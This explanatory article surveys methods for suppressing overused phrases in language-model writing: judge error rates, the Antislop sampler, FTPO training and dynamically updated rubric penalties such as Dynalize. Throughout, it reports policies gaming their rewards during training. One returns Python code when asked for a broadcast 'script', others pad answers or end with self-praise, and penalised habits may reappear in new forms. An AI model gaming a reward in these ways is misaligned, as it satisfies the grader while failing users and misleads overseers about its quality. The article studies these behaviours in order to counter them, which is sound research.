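If the judge wrongly flags 5% of clean responses, more than half of all groups of 16 clean responses will contain at least one false alarm. Each false alarm is especially harmful when a flag acts as a veto. Random mistakes mainly add noise, but the policy learns from consistent ones. For example, if the judge keeps flagging ordinary contrasts, the policy will learn to avoid sentences such as "A whale is not a fish."

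Small samples can't establish a low false-alarm rate. If the judge makes no mistakes on 100 clean passages, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the last row of the table would have 294 false alarms and 180 correct flags. It takes about 300 clean passages without a mistake to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%.

A second judge from another model family can reduce false alarms if the penalty applies only when both judges flag the response. Suppose both have the error rates in the table and make their mistakes independently. Together they would catch 81% of the tics and wrongly flag 0.25% of clean responses. When 2% of responses have the tic, precision would rise from 27% to 87%. If both judges make the same mistakes, precision would stay at 27%.

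Judges from different model families are likely to share mistakes, because the models have many of the same tics. In Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, each judge agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. When compared with human experts on a different set of answers, each judge scored only about 80 out of 100 on a measure that averages accuracy on passes and failures. Requiring all three to agree did not improve on the best single judge. The agreement and accuracy figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. Passages on which two judges disagree are good candidates for human review, and people should also check a sample of those on which the judges agree.

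Labelled passages test only the items already in the rubric. To find missing items, *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write responses that pass every item but do the task badly. A separate judge confirms each defect, and another model revises the rubric until the bad response loses points. Across nine sets of paired responses, the better response scored higher 77.1% of the time under the revised rubrics, compared with 70.1% under rubrics written in one step. The tests did not cover prose style, but a developer could ask a model for stories that pass every style item and still sound machine-written. A human editor should decide whether the stories sound machine-written, since a model judge may give high scores to the habits missing from the rubric.

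The developer needs to repeat the checks on new responses as training changes the policy. Suppose a judge catches 90% of one form of a tic and 10% of another. If the first form makes up 80% of cases, overall recall is 74%. Training will mainly suppress the first form, and once it is gone, recall falls to 10%. The reported rate of the tic will then be close to zero, even if the policy uses the second form more often than it did at the start.

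## Suppressing phrases without a judge

If a tic is a fixed string, such as "Elara" or "voice barely above a whisper", a program can find every use of it, which even a good judge can't guarantee. The program can then stop the model from writing the string, or turn each use into a training example.

The two simplest ways to suppress a string, forbidding it in the prompt and banning its tokens, are unreliable. When *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) tested a prompt that explicitly banned em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words, although GPT-5.4, which used few to begin with, stopped completely. Token banning gives a token a probability close to zero everywhere. Tokens are often pieces of words, so this can remove far more than intended. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a model might build from "cat" and "atonic". Banning its first token also bans every other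 word that starts with the token "cat".

### The Antislop sampler

A sampler is the software that picks each new token from the model's probabilities. Paech and colleagues' Antislop sampler lets the model write freely until a complete banned string appears. Suppose the text now reads "She answered, her voice barely above a whisper". The sampler finds the match, goes back to its first token, "voice", and lowers that token's probability at that position:

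$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

The ban strength $s$ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which divides the token's probability by ten billion. The sampler then draws again and continues from the new token, so the sentence might become "She answered, her eyes on the door". The model can still use "voice" anywhere else.

When the sampler draws again, it applies a min-p filter, which discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a low ban strength $s$, this filter produces a soft ban. In Paech and colleagues' example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" is on the list, $s$ is 0.2 and the filter's fraction is 0.1. The model starts with "The art of Tapestry", where "Tapestry" had a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", had 0.0005. The ban lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099, but "Mural" is still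 only about 5% as likely, so the filter discards it and the sampler picks "Tapestry" again. The sampler then ignores the match at that position to avoid an endless loop.

The same settings would usually remove the word when it is part of a cliché. Suppose a story reaches "a rich", and the most likely continuations are "tapestry" at 0.4, "mix" at 0.2 and "blend" at 0.1. The ban lowers "tapestry" to 0.004, which is 2% of the probability of "mix", so the filter discards it.

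A soft ban therefore treats the model's confidence as a sign that a word is necessary, so it can't distinguish a word the subject requires from a cliché the model is almost certain to write. A higher ban strength suppresses more of those clichés but also more necessary words. At 0.4, "Mural" would become about five times as likely as "Tapestry" in the weaving essay. Paech and colleagues still found 0.4 the best compromise. It removed about 90% of the listed patterns from ordinary stories, and the model could still use a listed phrase when the prompt demanded it three times.

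The sampler also accepts search patterns for whole constructions. With patterns for "not X, but Y", the small model qwen3-4b stopped producing matches. But every pattern on the published list begins with a negation such as "isn't", "not" or "no longer", so the sampler would miss "More than a building, the library is a promise".

Models can get around bans on single words too. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) found that translation models sometimes produced a slightly different form of a forbidden word, especially in languages with many word endings. Training the models to avoid word stems helped but made the translations worse. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), where language models play the word-guessing game Taboo, one method compares the stem of each finished word with the forbidden stems. This catches "tapestries" as well as "tapestry", but the model can still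 express the same idea with a synonym or a longer phrase.

The sampler's main practical drawback is that it is slow, because it discards text each time it backtracks. Throughput fell by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so each response took about 25 times as much computing time with the longer list. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst cases. Few applications need such long lists, and the implementation checks for matches only after generating a chunk of text.

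### Final Token Preference Optimization

To avoid this cost, Paech and colleagues use the sampler's corrections to train the model itself. Their method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), learns from examples with three parts:

- **Context:** a request for a story, followed by "Once upon a time, Princess"
- **Rejected token:** "Elara"
- **Chosen tokens:** "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde"

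The context stops where the banned string would begin. The chosen tokens are alternatives that passed the min-p filter at that point, so the model already gave them a reasonable probability.

This gives FTPO an advantage over a penalty in reinforcement learning, which has no effect when every response in a group contains the tic. FTPO can work even if every response contains "Elara", as long as other names are plausible where the model would write it.

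The training adjusts logits, the raw scores that a function called softmax turns into probabilities. Let $y_r$ be the rejected token's logit, $y_c$ a chosen token's, and $\Delta_c = y_c - y_r$ the chosen token's lead. The preference loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log\left(1 + e^{m-\Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{m-\Delta_c}{m}\right)\right)$$

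where $m$ is the lead that each chosen token should reach, 2 by default. If "Nadia" is behind "Elara", its weight $w_c$ is 1. When it leads by 1, the weight is 0.5, and when it leads by 2, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as "Elara", the weight is zero and the training stops pushing it further ahead.

Two other losses keep the model close to its original logits, $y^{\text{ref}}$. For the set $T$ of chosen and rejected tokens, small changes up to $\tau$ are free. For the set $N$ of all other tokens, every change counts:

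$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\left(|y_j - y_j^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\, 0\right)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} \left(y_j - y_j^{\text{ref}}\right)^2$$

The total loss is the preference loss plus a weighted sum of these two terms. The published settings use a weight of 0.05 for the tokens in $T$ and 0.4 for the rest, so training can shift the names in the example much more freely than other words.

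The penalties apply to logits because probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose "Elara" has a probability of 0.6, the four chosen names have 0.2 between them, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.2. If training lowers only the logit of "Elara", by 4, its probability falls to about 0.03. The other tokens' share then rises from 0.2 to 0.49, although their logits haven't changed. A penalty on changes in probability would push those unrelated tokens back down, which a penalty on logits avoids. A drop of 4 is realistic, since the logits of rejected tokens fell by 3.9 on average in one of Paech and colleagues' runs.

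They also tested training without these safeguards. When they effectively disabled the cutoff at $m$, the writing score fell from 67.8 to 19.6 out of 100 and the model repeated single words. Without the penalty on changes to the chosen and rejected tokens, the score was 39.7. When they made that penalty eight times as strong, the writing stayed good but the training removed only 56% of the banned patterns.

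### Results on Gemma

The main experiment used gemma-3-12b and lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which used the same training examples but with one chosen token per example. They tested the models on 1,000 story prompts that were not in the training data.

| Model | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Lexical diversity |
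|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO never lowered the writing score by more than 1%, although the model trained on 2,000 patterns lost 7% on long stories. DPO lowered the writing score by 5 to 13 points according to these scores, or 6 to 15 according to the paper's text. The sampler removed every listed pattern and scored slightly above the original model. Token banning with 8,000 patterns reduced the writing score to 28 and made the output repetitive and incoherent.

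FTPO also removed 89% of a 1,000-pattern list from Mistral-Small, but only 66% from Llama-3.3-70B. The Llama model deteriorated easily, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer.

Suppressing the phrases needs no judge, but GPT-5 scored the quality of the short stories and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the long ones. According to Thoughtworks' *Anti-slopping*, a summary from the employer of co-author Allen Roush, GPT-5 was used in place of human graders. GPT-5's rubric covered grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. The scores are therefore good evidence that FTPO didn't damage the model's prose, but weak evidence that readers would find it less mechanical. Paech and colleagues call for a replication with human raters.

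### Whether other phrases take over

The sampler and FTPO both replace a banned phrase with something the model was already likely to write. Suppose a model names 60% of its princesses Elara, 20% Isolde and 20% something else. If the sampler bans "Elara" and draws from the other names in proportion to their probabilities, Isolde's share rises to 50%. Removing a choice with share $p$ multiplies every other share by $1/(1-p)$, so banning the most dominant tics should inflate their replacements the most. FTPO may spread the replacements more evenly, because it stops raising a name's probability once that name leads "Elara" by the required margin and concentrates on the less likely names.

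Neither of the main measurements in the Gemma experiment could detect this. The suppression rate counts only the listed patterns. Lexical diversity depends on how many different words a text uses, so replacing every "Elara" with "Isolde" would hardly affect it.

In the appendices, Paech and colleagues recount overused patterns after training for one model, an FTPO-trained Gemma. They compare the resulting list, its slop fingerprint, with those of other models and several human authors. The trained model was closer to the human authors than any other model was, which suggests that it didn't simply pick up phrases common to other models. However, the comparison uses the order of items on each list, not the size of their ratios, and the paper doesn't print the trained model's list. A model with strong new habits that no other model shares could also be close to the human authors.

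The published settings for the 2,000-pattern run suggest that Paech and colleagues expected some displacement. According to a comment in the settings, further rounds of generation can catch slop that emerges after the first ban. The software does recount patterns after generating text with the sampler, but under these settings it adds no new ones to the list, so all 2,000 came from the original model's output.

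*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, an independent study, tested 20 models, including a version of Gemma 3 27B trained with FTPO. It reports that this version suppressed the names on its list, but other names became common. The study measured concentration as the probability that two randomly chosen characters share a name. It also tested prompts that banned each model's 20 most frequent names. On average, the ban reduced matches on previously common names from 7.0% to 0.2%, while matches on other names accounted for another 1.4%. Under the ban, for example, the FTPO-trained model named 51 characters Fitzwilliam. The total was still less than a quarter of the original 7.3%, so new names replaced only part of the old repetition.

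A list that changes as the model writes did better. In a method called speculative naming, from the same study, the model writes a story with placeholders for names and then proposes five sets of names. A program chooses a set in which no name accounts for 2% or more of the characters in the model's original stories or in the stories written so far. If the model starts overusing "Kaelen", the program starts rejecting that name too. The chance of a match fell to 0.4%, but the method used 3.3 times as many tokens as the original. Names suit this method because a program can swap them without rewriting the sentence, which is rarely possible with a phrase such as "heart hammered against her ribs".

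### Reducing "not X but Y" to the human rate

Banning a name such as Elara does little harm, but human writers often have good reasons to use "not X but Y". In a July 2026 preprint, Boggia therefore aims for the human rate in each genre. The preprint covers epanorthosis, the classical name for going back to correct or strengthen what one has just said. The English counts for Claude and human writers also include "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence form "Not X. Y."

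| Genre | Human uses per 10,000 words | Model uses per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Promotional text | not measured | 26.4 |

The overuse in oratory came from the two larger models. Haiku, the smallest, matched the human rate with 15 uses, while Sonnet had 37 and Opus 46.

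These rates depend heavily on the detector. Boggia didn't validate the English version separately. If its precision matches the Italian version's, 82% on model text and 17% on human text, the true rates in oratory are about 27.5 for models and 2.5 for people, an elevenfold difference instead of a twofold one. In informal questions and answers, they are 1.1 for models and 1.4 for people, so models hardly underuse the construction. This correction is rough because it ignores uses the detector missed, but it shows how far a wrong human baseline could move the target.

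Boggia tested the remedies in Italian. A one-sentence instruction in the prompt to avoid the construction cut its rate in the Claude models' responses by 72% in oratory, 70% in argument and 48% in promotional text, though the last reduction was not statistically significant. In a separate test, generating six responses and keeping the one with the fewest uses cut the rate by about two-thirds. Having the model rewrite its draft removed the construction completely.

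Training gave mixed results. Boggia trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that can be scaled or removed. One trained with DPO on 570 pairs of responses increased the rate from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. Another, trained for the open model Qwen2.5-7B to imitate 797 plain responses, cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7, well below the human rate.

Boggia then varied the strength of the second adapter. At 75% strength, arguments had 12.3 uses per 10,000 words, close to the human rate of about 12, but speeches had none. At 25% strength, promotional text had 96.0 uses, more than the 68.5 it had with no adapter. A developer would therefore have to choose a separate setting for each genre.

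These are pilot results. The scaling test used two prompts per genre and six responses per prompt, with no significance test. The starting rate varied from about 60 to 75 across runs, so the apparent increase after DPO could be due to chance. The human rate for Italian argument comes from one author, Beccaria. Boggia checked only informally whether the adapter's responses were still coherent and on topic.

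### When a string list is enough

A string list works well for a phrase that has few legitimate uses and few variants, such as an overused name or "voice barely above a whisper". The developer needs to count the model's overused phrases again afterwards, because the list can't detect new phrases that replace the listed ones.

The phrase "rather than" is much harder to target. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026) found it seven times as often in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. Two annotators, who didn't know where each passage came from, found only about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying. A ban would therefore remove about nine acceptable uses for every annoying one. The annoying uses tended to present the rejected alternative less favourably, which a judge could look for but a string search couldn't.

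However, the two annotators seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, so a judge would have no stable standard for single sentences. Their reactions to whole papers were more similar, with each annotator finding at least one annoying use in about half of the 2026 papers. For a phrase like this, counting its uses across a long text may be more reliable than judging each one.

A judge is needed when the fault depends on meaning, as with over-explanation or an empty contrast. A developer can run the judge on less text by having a program find possible cases and the judge decide which are real, much as Boggia proposes for measuring epanorthosis. But the Italian detector found only 52% of the genuine cases that people had marked, so the judge should also read some complete responses in which the program found nothing.

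## Adding penalties while training runs

A fixed list of penalties describes the faults a policy had when someone last examined it, but training keeps changing the policy. Huang and colleagues updated Rubicon's list by hand. They based the items against opening praise and self-praise on suspiciously high-scoring responses from early runs on a small number of skills, and applied those items in all later stages of training.

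The later stages added more complex tasks, and the list could not include tricks that first appeared in them. To catch such a trick, the developers would have had to inspect new responses, add an item to the list and restart from an earlier point.

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how long fixed rubric items keep working. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps on user requests, each with its own rubric, and had Gemini 3 Pro compare the policy's answers with GPT-4.1's on 300 other prompts. With fixed rubrics, the policy's win rate peaked around step 100 and then fell. Adding two general criteria against reward hacking delayed the decline until about step 220. With the paper's own method, which revises the rubrics throughout training, the win rate was still rising at step 300. The win rate measures overall quality, so the timing may be different for tics, but a fixed list that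 works for 200 steps can evidently fail later in the same run.

*EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that a fixed rubric may also be so strict at the start of training that a weak policy's responses all score badly, which leaves little difference between their scores to learn from.

### How Dynalize adds and retires penalties

Dynalize, the method that Baldo and colleagues published in October 2026, inspects responses while training continues. It keeps a reward model as the main measure of quality and subtracts penalties from a changing list, called the buffer. At training step $t$, a response earns the reward

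$$R_t = s - \lambda \sum_{j \in P_t} v_j$$

where $s$ is the reward model's score, $P_t$ is the set of penalties active at that step, and $v_j$ is 1 if the judge finds fault $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. If a counselling reply scores 1.3 but has three of the listed faults, its reward is −0.2, so a plainer reply that scores 0.8 and has none of them does better.

The buffer changes in a repeating cycle:

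1. Every five training steps, a large language model called the proposer (GLM 5.2) reads 32 of the 512 responses from the previous step, two from each of 16 prompts. It also receives their reward-model scores and the active penalties.
2. The proposer looks for flaws in responses that scored above the average for their prompt, since training already discourages the others. It describes each flaw in one or two sentences and must cite examples from at least two prompts.
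3. In a second pass, a language model compares the candidates with the active penalties and discards any that overlap. Its instructions are to treat doubtful cases as duplicates.
4. At most one new penalty enters the buffer.
5. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, judges every new response against all the active penalties at once.
6. A penalty leaves the buffer if none of the sampled responses triggers it in a given step.

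The proposer works in the background, and training continues with the old list until the new one is ready.

Because the proposer receives 32 responses together, it can detect repetition that a judge of single responses would miss. It can still miss a habit that is just starting. If a habit appears independently in 2% of responses, it will occur under two or more prompts in only about 13% of samples, compared with 84% of samples if it appears in 10% of responses.

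The proposer's instructions also limit what it can report. Baldo and colleagues want penalties to cover habits that do harm only when repeated, such as using "Okay", but in their published prompt they ask for flaws that definitely make a reply worse and that a judge can identify from that reply alone. A lighthouse keeper named Elias would not meet that standard. None of the 15 penalties the proposer wrote for stories names an overused word.

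Some penalties don't meet the standard either. At step 25 of the story-writing run, the proposer wrote an item penalizing stories of well over 2,000 words "while lower-scored responses in the same group are more focused and proportionate". The judge sees only one story, so it can't make that comparison. Before items reach the buffer, a developer could have a program reject any that mention other responses.

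The retirement rule keeps a penalty active as long as the judge finds any example of the habit, even if people use the same phrase as often as the model does. False alarms could also keep a penalty active long after the habit has gone. If the rule covers all 512 responses and the judge wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, the chance of a step with no flags is only about 0.6%.

### Results in counselling and fiction

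Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on the two tasks where they had observed reward hacking. In the counselling task, the policy wrote the next reply in conversations drawn from a private set of 10,000 samples, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the fiction task, the policy wrote stories for 12,414 prompts from LitBench, and the reward model was a public one trained on readers' preferences. The Dynalize runs used the same Qwen models and 200 steps as the runs without penalties described earlier.

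The external test for counselling was MindEval, in which the policy holds ten-turn conversations with 50 simulated patients and a judge scores it from 1 to 6. The test for fiction was EQ-Bench's creative-writing test, in which a judge reads 96 stories and the result is a score out of 100. The late averages in the table cover steps 150 to 200.

| | Counselling, reward model only | Counselling, Dynalize | Stories, reward model only | Stories, Dynalize |
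|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Late average | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward-model score, late | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the policy ended with higher reward-model scores and lower test scores on both tasks. With Dynalize, test scores at step 200 were also below their peaks, but they had dropped less than half as much.

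Stopping the ordinary runs at their best checkpoints would be simpler and would recover much of the difference. In counselling, the score would be 3.69, two-thirds of the way from 3.39 to Dynalize's 3.84. In fiction, early stopping would recover 60% of the difference. The remaining improvement, 0.15 points in counselling and 1.9 in fiction, is better evidence that the penalties let the policy learn something useful that it did not learn from the reward model alone.

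In counselling, about half of the overall gain came from a more natural style. MindEval averages five scores, one of which measures whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and formulaic structure. Late in training, Dynalize averaged 3.66 on this score, compared with 2.52 for the run without penalties. The other four scores, which cover areas including clinical accuracy and the relationship with the patient, rose by 0.19 to 0.35 points.

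Dynalize also did better in a separate experiment with longer training conversations, in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply together with the conversation so far, so it could in principle lower the score of a third reply that began with "Okay". But without penalties, the policy's MindEval score rose and then fell while its reward-model score kept rising. With Dynalize, the MindEval score stayed high. The proposer found some of the same faults as before, including several questions in one reply, and some new ones, such as routinely ending by asking whether the patient wanted to discuss anything else.

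### Habits that spread without penalties

Without penalties, "Okay" spread to about 60% of counselling replies and "galactic" to almost all stories. In the Dynalize run, "Okay" spread in the same way at first and came under control only after a penalty explicitly covered it. That penalty was probably the item the proposer added at step 47, which lists "Okay, so" among its examples of conversational filler.

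The policy's habits also spread to its reasoning, the text it writes before its answer. The story prompts come from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, and in the run without penalties, the share of reasoning texts that named the forum rose from 1% to 59%. A developer who checks only final answers could miss this change. The reward model scored only the finished stories, but the policy writes each story as a continuation of its reasoning, so an update that makes a story more likely can also reinforce the reasoning that led to it. Baldo and colleagues report that Dynalize suppressed such patterns in the reasoning as well.

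The training judge applied all 20 counselling penalties to replies to 1,000 new conversations, to measure the faults that a program can't count. Over 90% of the replies from the policy trained without penalties had at least one fault, and the average was more than four per reply. Dynalize's replies averaged fewer than two. The average had almost tripled during training without penalties, so it must have started at roughly one and a half. Dynalize therefore seems to have kept the average close to its starting level, without removing most of the faults that were already there.

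The most common faults became much rarer but never disappeared. They included telling patients what they had realized before the patients said it themselves, asking several questions at once, and using conversational filler. Five less common faults, including excessive em dashes, disappeared within a few steps of being penalized, and their penalties left the buffer.

### Whether penalized habits returned in another form

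The counselling run gives some evidence of displacement, because the proposer described over-explaining five times.

| Step | What the penalty describes |
|---|---|
| 25 | Several sentences of science, such as how an exercise affects the nervous system, before a simple activity |
| 57 | An explanation of how a suggested exercise works, such as "trains your attention" |
| 102 | A short lecture on why a symptom matters, such as how sleep affects mood |
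| 162 | An extended explanation of how a technique works, such as "it sends a signal to your brain" |
| 177 | Several sentences on why a technique works before the reply proposes it |

The policy's lecturing may have changed form. The policy may have replaced several sentences of science with a short phrase, which the item from step 25 would miss and the item from step 57 would catch. It may then have moved from explaining exercises to explaining symptoms, which the item from step 102 covers. If so, the policy kept lecturing because the reward model still rewarded it, and each penalty removed only one version.

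The other reading is that the duplicate check failed. The check is supposed to discard a candidate that rewords, narrows or broadens an active penalty. Yet the items from steps 57 and 162 both describe an explanation of how an exercise works, and those from steps 25 and 177 both describe several sentences about the nervous system before a suggestion. The list contains other close pairs, such as the items from steps 30 and 117 against restating the patient's words at length.

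Duplicates could also appear after a penalty was retired, even if the checker worked correctly, because it compares candidates only with active penalties. The penalty from step 162 was among those that left the buffer quickly. If it was no longer active by step 177, the proposer could have added nearly the same one again. The policy may have returned to the habit as soon as the penalty stopped applying.

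A developer could tell these explanations apart by applying the item from step 25 to the responses that prompted the item from step 57. If the judge flags them and the first item was still active, the duplicate check failed. If the judge passes them, either the habit had changed form or the judge had missed it. The answer also matters for the reward, because four active items for one habit would deduct 2 points from a single reply, about twice the average reward-model score late in the counselling runs.

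The story run had a similar problem with length. The proposer wrote penalties for overlong stories at steps 25, 30 and 45, then another at step 50 for sentimental endings that continue after the plot is over. Baldo and colleagues count the step 45 penalty as a return of the step 25 one, so the earlier version had apparently left the buffer. That version relied on a comparison with stories that the judge couldn't see, so the judge may never have flagged the fault, which would have caused the penalty to be retired.

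Baldo and colleagues also print four pairs of counselling replies from the end of training. Three of the four replies from the policy trained without penalties begin with "Okay", and none of the Dynalize replies do. But one Dynalize reply begins with "Got it". Another asks whether a place was special "or just a spontaneous thing", although one of the penalties targets questions that offer a choice of answers. Three of the four Dynalize replies contain an em dash. Four chosen examples can't show how common these habits are, but counting "Got it" across the 1,000 test conversations would show whether it had replaced "Okay".

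#### Retraining the reward model

If the reward model favours a fault, a developer might try to correct the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues did this for counselling, using replies from training. For each prompt, they chose a reply that had none of the known faults and had scored in the top quarter under the old reward model. They paired it with a reply that had at least one fault and marked the clean reply as better. They added the new pairs, about 15,000, to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

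On Baldo and colleagues' test set, the new reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.61% against 78.48%). But when they trained a policy on its score alone, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing. They then ran Dynalize with the new reward model. Dynalize's proposer found 15 faults, which they describe as mostly different from the first set.

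The difference is smaller than that description suggests. Judging by their wording, six of the 15 penalties closely match items from the first list. They cover over-explaining, restating the patient's words (two items), asking several questions at once (two items) and offering a choice of answers. The new examples may not have taught the reward model to stop favouring those habits. We can't tell from the overall accuracy figure, which doesn't show how the reward model scored replies with each fault.

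Some of the other faults were new, and two were almost the opposite of the earlier ones. The first reward model had encouraged long replies full of explanation. With the second, the proposer reported single words and fragments such as "Night." and "Talk soon." that ended conversations without warmth. Perhaps the clean replies in the new pairs tended to be shorter, so the reward model learned to favour brevity in general. This is the best evidence in the study that correcting one set of habits can encourage others, although Baldo and colleagues don't report how often the short replies appeared.

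The duplicates also persisted. Baldo and colleagues say that this run used a "corrected proposal filter", but don't explain what was wrong with the old one. The list still contains two very similar items on restating the patient's words and two on asking several questions at once.

### How independent the tests were

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged both benchmarks, so training against the penalties may raise GLM 5.2's scores more than it improves the writing for readers. For counselling, Baldo and colleagues had two other models score the same conversations. Late in training, Dynalize's advantage was 0.46 points with Kimi-K3 as the judge, 0.64 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 0.45 with GLM 5.2. The counselling gain therefore doesn't depend on having GLM 5.2 as the judge. However, GLM 5.2 also played the patients in those conversations, and three of the five people who created Dynalize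 also helped create MindEval.

They report no second judge for the stories, so the 4.8-point advantage could partly reflect GLM 5.2 favoring stories without the faults it had itself identified.

The fault counts have a different weakness, because they come from the same judge that trained the policy. If that judge missed some versions of a fault, training would have favoured those versions and the count would have fallen anyway. Baldo and colleagues could have checked for this with a stronger second judge, as Yang and colleagues did. The counts for "Okay" and "galactic" are more reliable, since a program can find both words without a judge.

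No human readers compared the replies or the stories. The results appear to come from a single run of each method on each task, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences. Baldo and colleagues plan to release their code once the paper is accepted, which would help others repeat the experiments with human judges.

### Comparing responses with a reference answer

Li and colleagues instead have GPT-4.1 write a reference answer to every prompt before training. At each training step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring response with that reference. If the response has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds one that forbids the trick, and a response that breaks the new rule receives no reward. If the judge finds no trick, it looks for an important difference in quality and uses it to make the rubric more precise.

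In one example, a user asked for a sports broadcast script and the policy returned Python code, because the rubric required only "a script". The judge added a rule that the script must be for a broadcast. In other cases, it added rules against padding an answer with repeated paragraphs and against ending with praise for the answer. Huang and colleagues found similar self-praise by hand.

The judge was much more accurate when it used a reference answer. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 reviewed every case where the judge claimed to have found a trick. Both agreed with it in 95.2% of cases when it had used a reference answer, but in only 65.3% when it had not. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 cases and agreed with the judge in 99.1% of those with a reference answer and 67.1% of those without.

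Dynalize uses no reference answers, so some of its penalties may target good writing. The error rate may be lower than a third, because the model that proposes penalties is newer and must find examples under at least two prompts. But Baldo and colleagues report no comparable review of their penalties. A developer could ask a counsellor or an editor to approve each one, which would be little work with only 15 or 20 per run.

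The method improves style only modestly compared with ordinary training on fixed rubrics. Li and colleagues report that it raised the policy's score on style instructions in one benchmark from 48.0 to 94.7, but ordinary training had already raised that score to 91.0. The benchmark also tests whether a response follows a requested style, not whether it avoids tics that nobody mentioned. A reference answer from GPT-4.1 would contain GPT-4.1's own tics, so comparing the policy's response with it would not reveal habits that the two models share. References written by people would work better but cost more.

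Rewriting old criteria could help with the duplicates in Dynalize's list. After step 57, for example, the proposer could have broadened the first item on over-explaining, so that only one penalty covered the habit. The drawback of Li and colleagues' method is that it made each training step take 41% longer.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier method of this kind to train a model that writes research reports. For each prompt, a language model reads all the sampled responses and writes new criteria, including negative ones for faults such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. Training with only the original criteria lowered the average benchmark score by up to 2 points.

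Their rule for removing criteria differs from Dynalize's. They drop any criterion on which all the responses to a prompt receive the same score, then keep a limited number of the remaining criteria, choosing the ones whose scores vary most. Scores on a yes/no penalty vary most when half the responses have the fault. This rule keeps the penalties that most affect the advantages, but it can remove a penalty while the fault is still present, either because the fault is rare or because every response has it.

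*RubricArmor* (2026) objects that all these methods react to faults the policy has already produced. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge this limit in Dynalize, where the policy had been producing the "Okay" openings for many steps before a penalty applied. A developer can reduce the delay by starting with penalties for tics already measured in the policy and using the proposer to look for new ones.

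## Testing whether the tics are gone or have moved

After training, the prose may still sound mechanical even if every penalized tic is rare. A test of whether the tics have moved has to look for patterns that nobody had listed when training began, and where to look depends on how a tic can move.

### Four forms of displacement

A near substitute can replace a tic. *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments* describes a coding session in which the user switched from Fable to Opus 5, both Claude models. Fable had put 11 em dashes in the code comments, while Opus 5 wrote double hyphens. The double hyphens interrupt sentences in the same way, but a search for the em dash character would miss them.

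TechTarget's *Why AI writing can't be great* predicts a similar swap, using an invented example in which a user forbids em dashes and the model uses semicolons instead. Counts for Claude Opus 5.5 don't fit that prediction. Playtech's *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente* reports an analysis by Arena, a platform on which people compare chatbots, in which em dashes fell from 15.2 per 1,000 words in Opus 5 to 0.8 in Opus 5.5, and semicolons fell from 6.10 to 1.64. Full stops may have replaced many of them, since the average sentence shrank from 12.14 words to 10.03 while responses grew from 453 words to 481. A typical response therefore went from about 37 sentences to 48, while losing six or seven em dashes and two semicolons.

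A model can also replace one phrase with another of the same kind, often in a different sentence. According to TSN's *Эти слова выдают ИИ*, Opus 5.5 uses "it's not X, it's Y" much less than earlier versions but tends to write "more than X, it's Y".

Zamaraeva and colleagues measured a shift like this within single documents. They had models write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, then revise them in response to a critical review. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers on 2026 topics, "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 uses per 1,000 words, but "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94. Their combined rate rose slightly, from 3.66 to 3.83. When the model removed a "rather than", it seldom put another contrast in the same sentence, so most of the new contrasts must have appeared elsewhere. A developer who only compared old and new versions of each sentence would miss them. Nobody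 had penalized "rather than", so the result only illustrates how displacement under a penalty might look.

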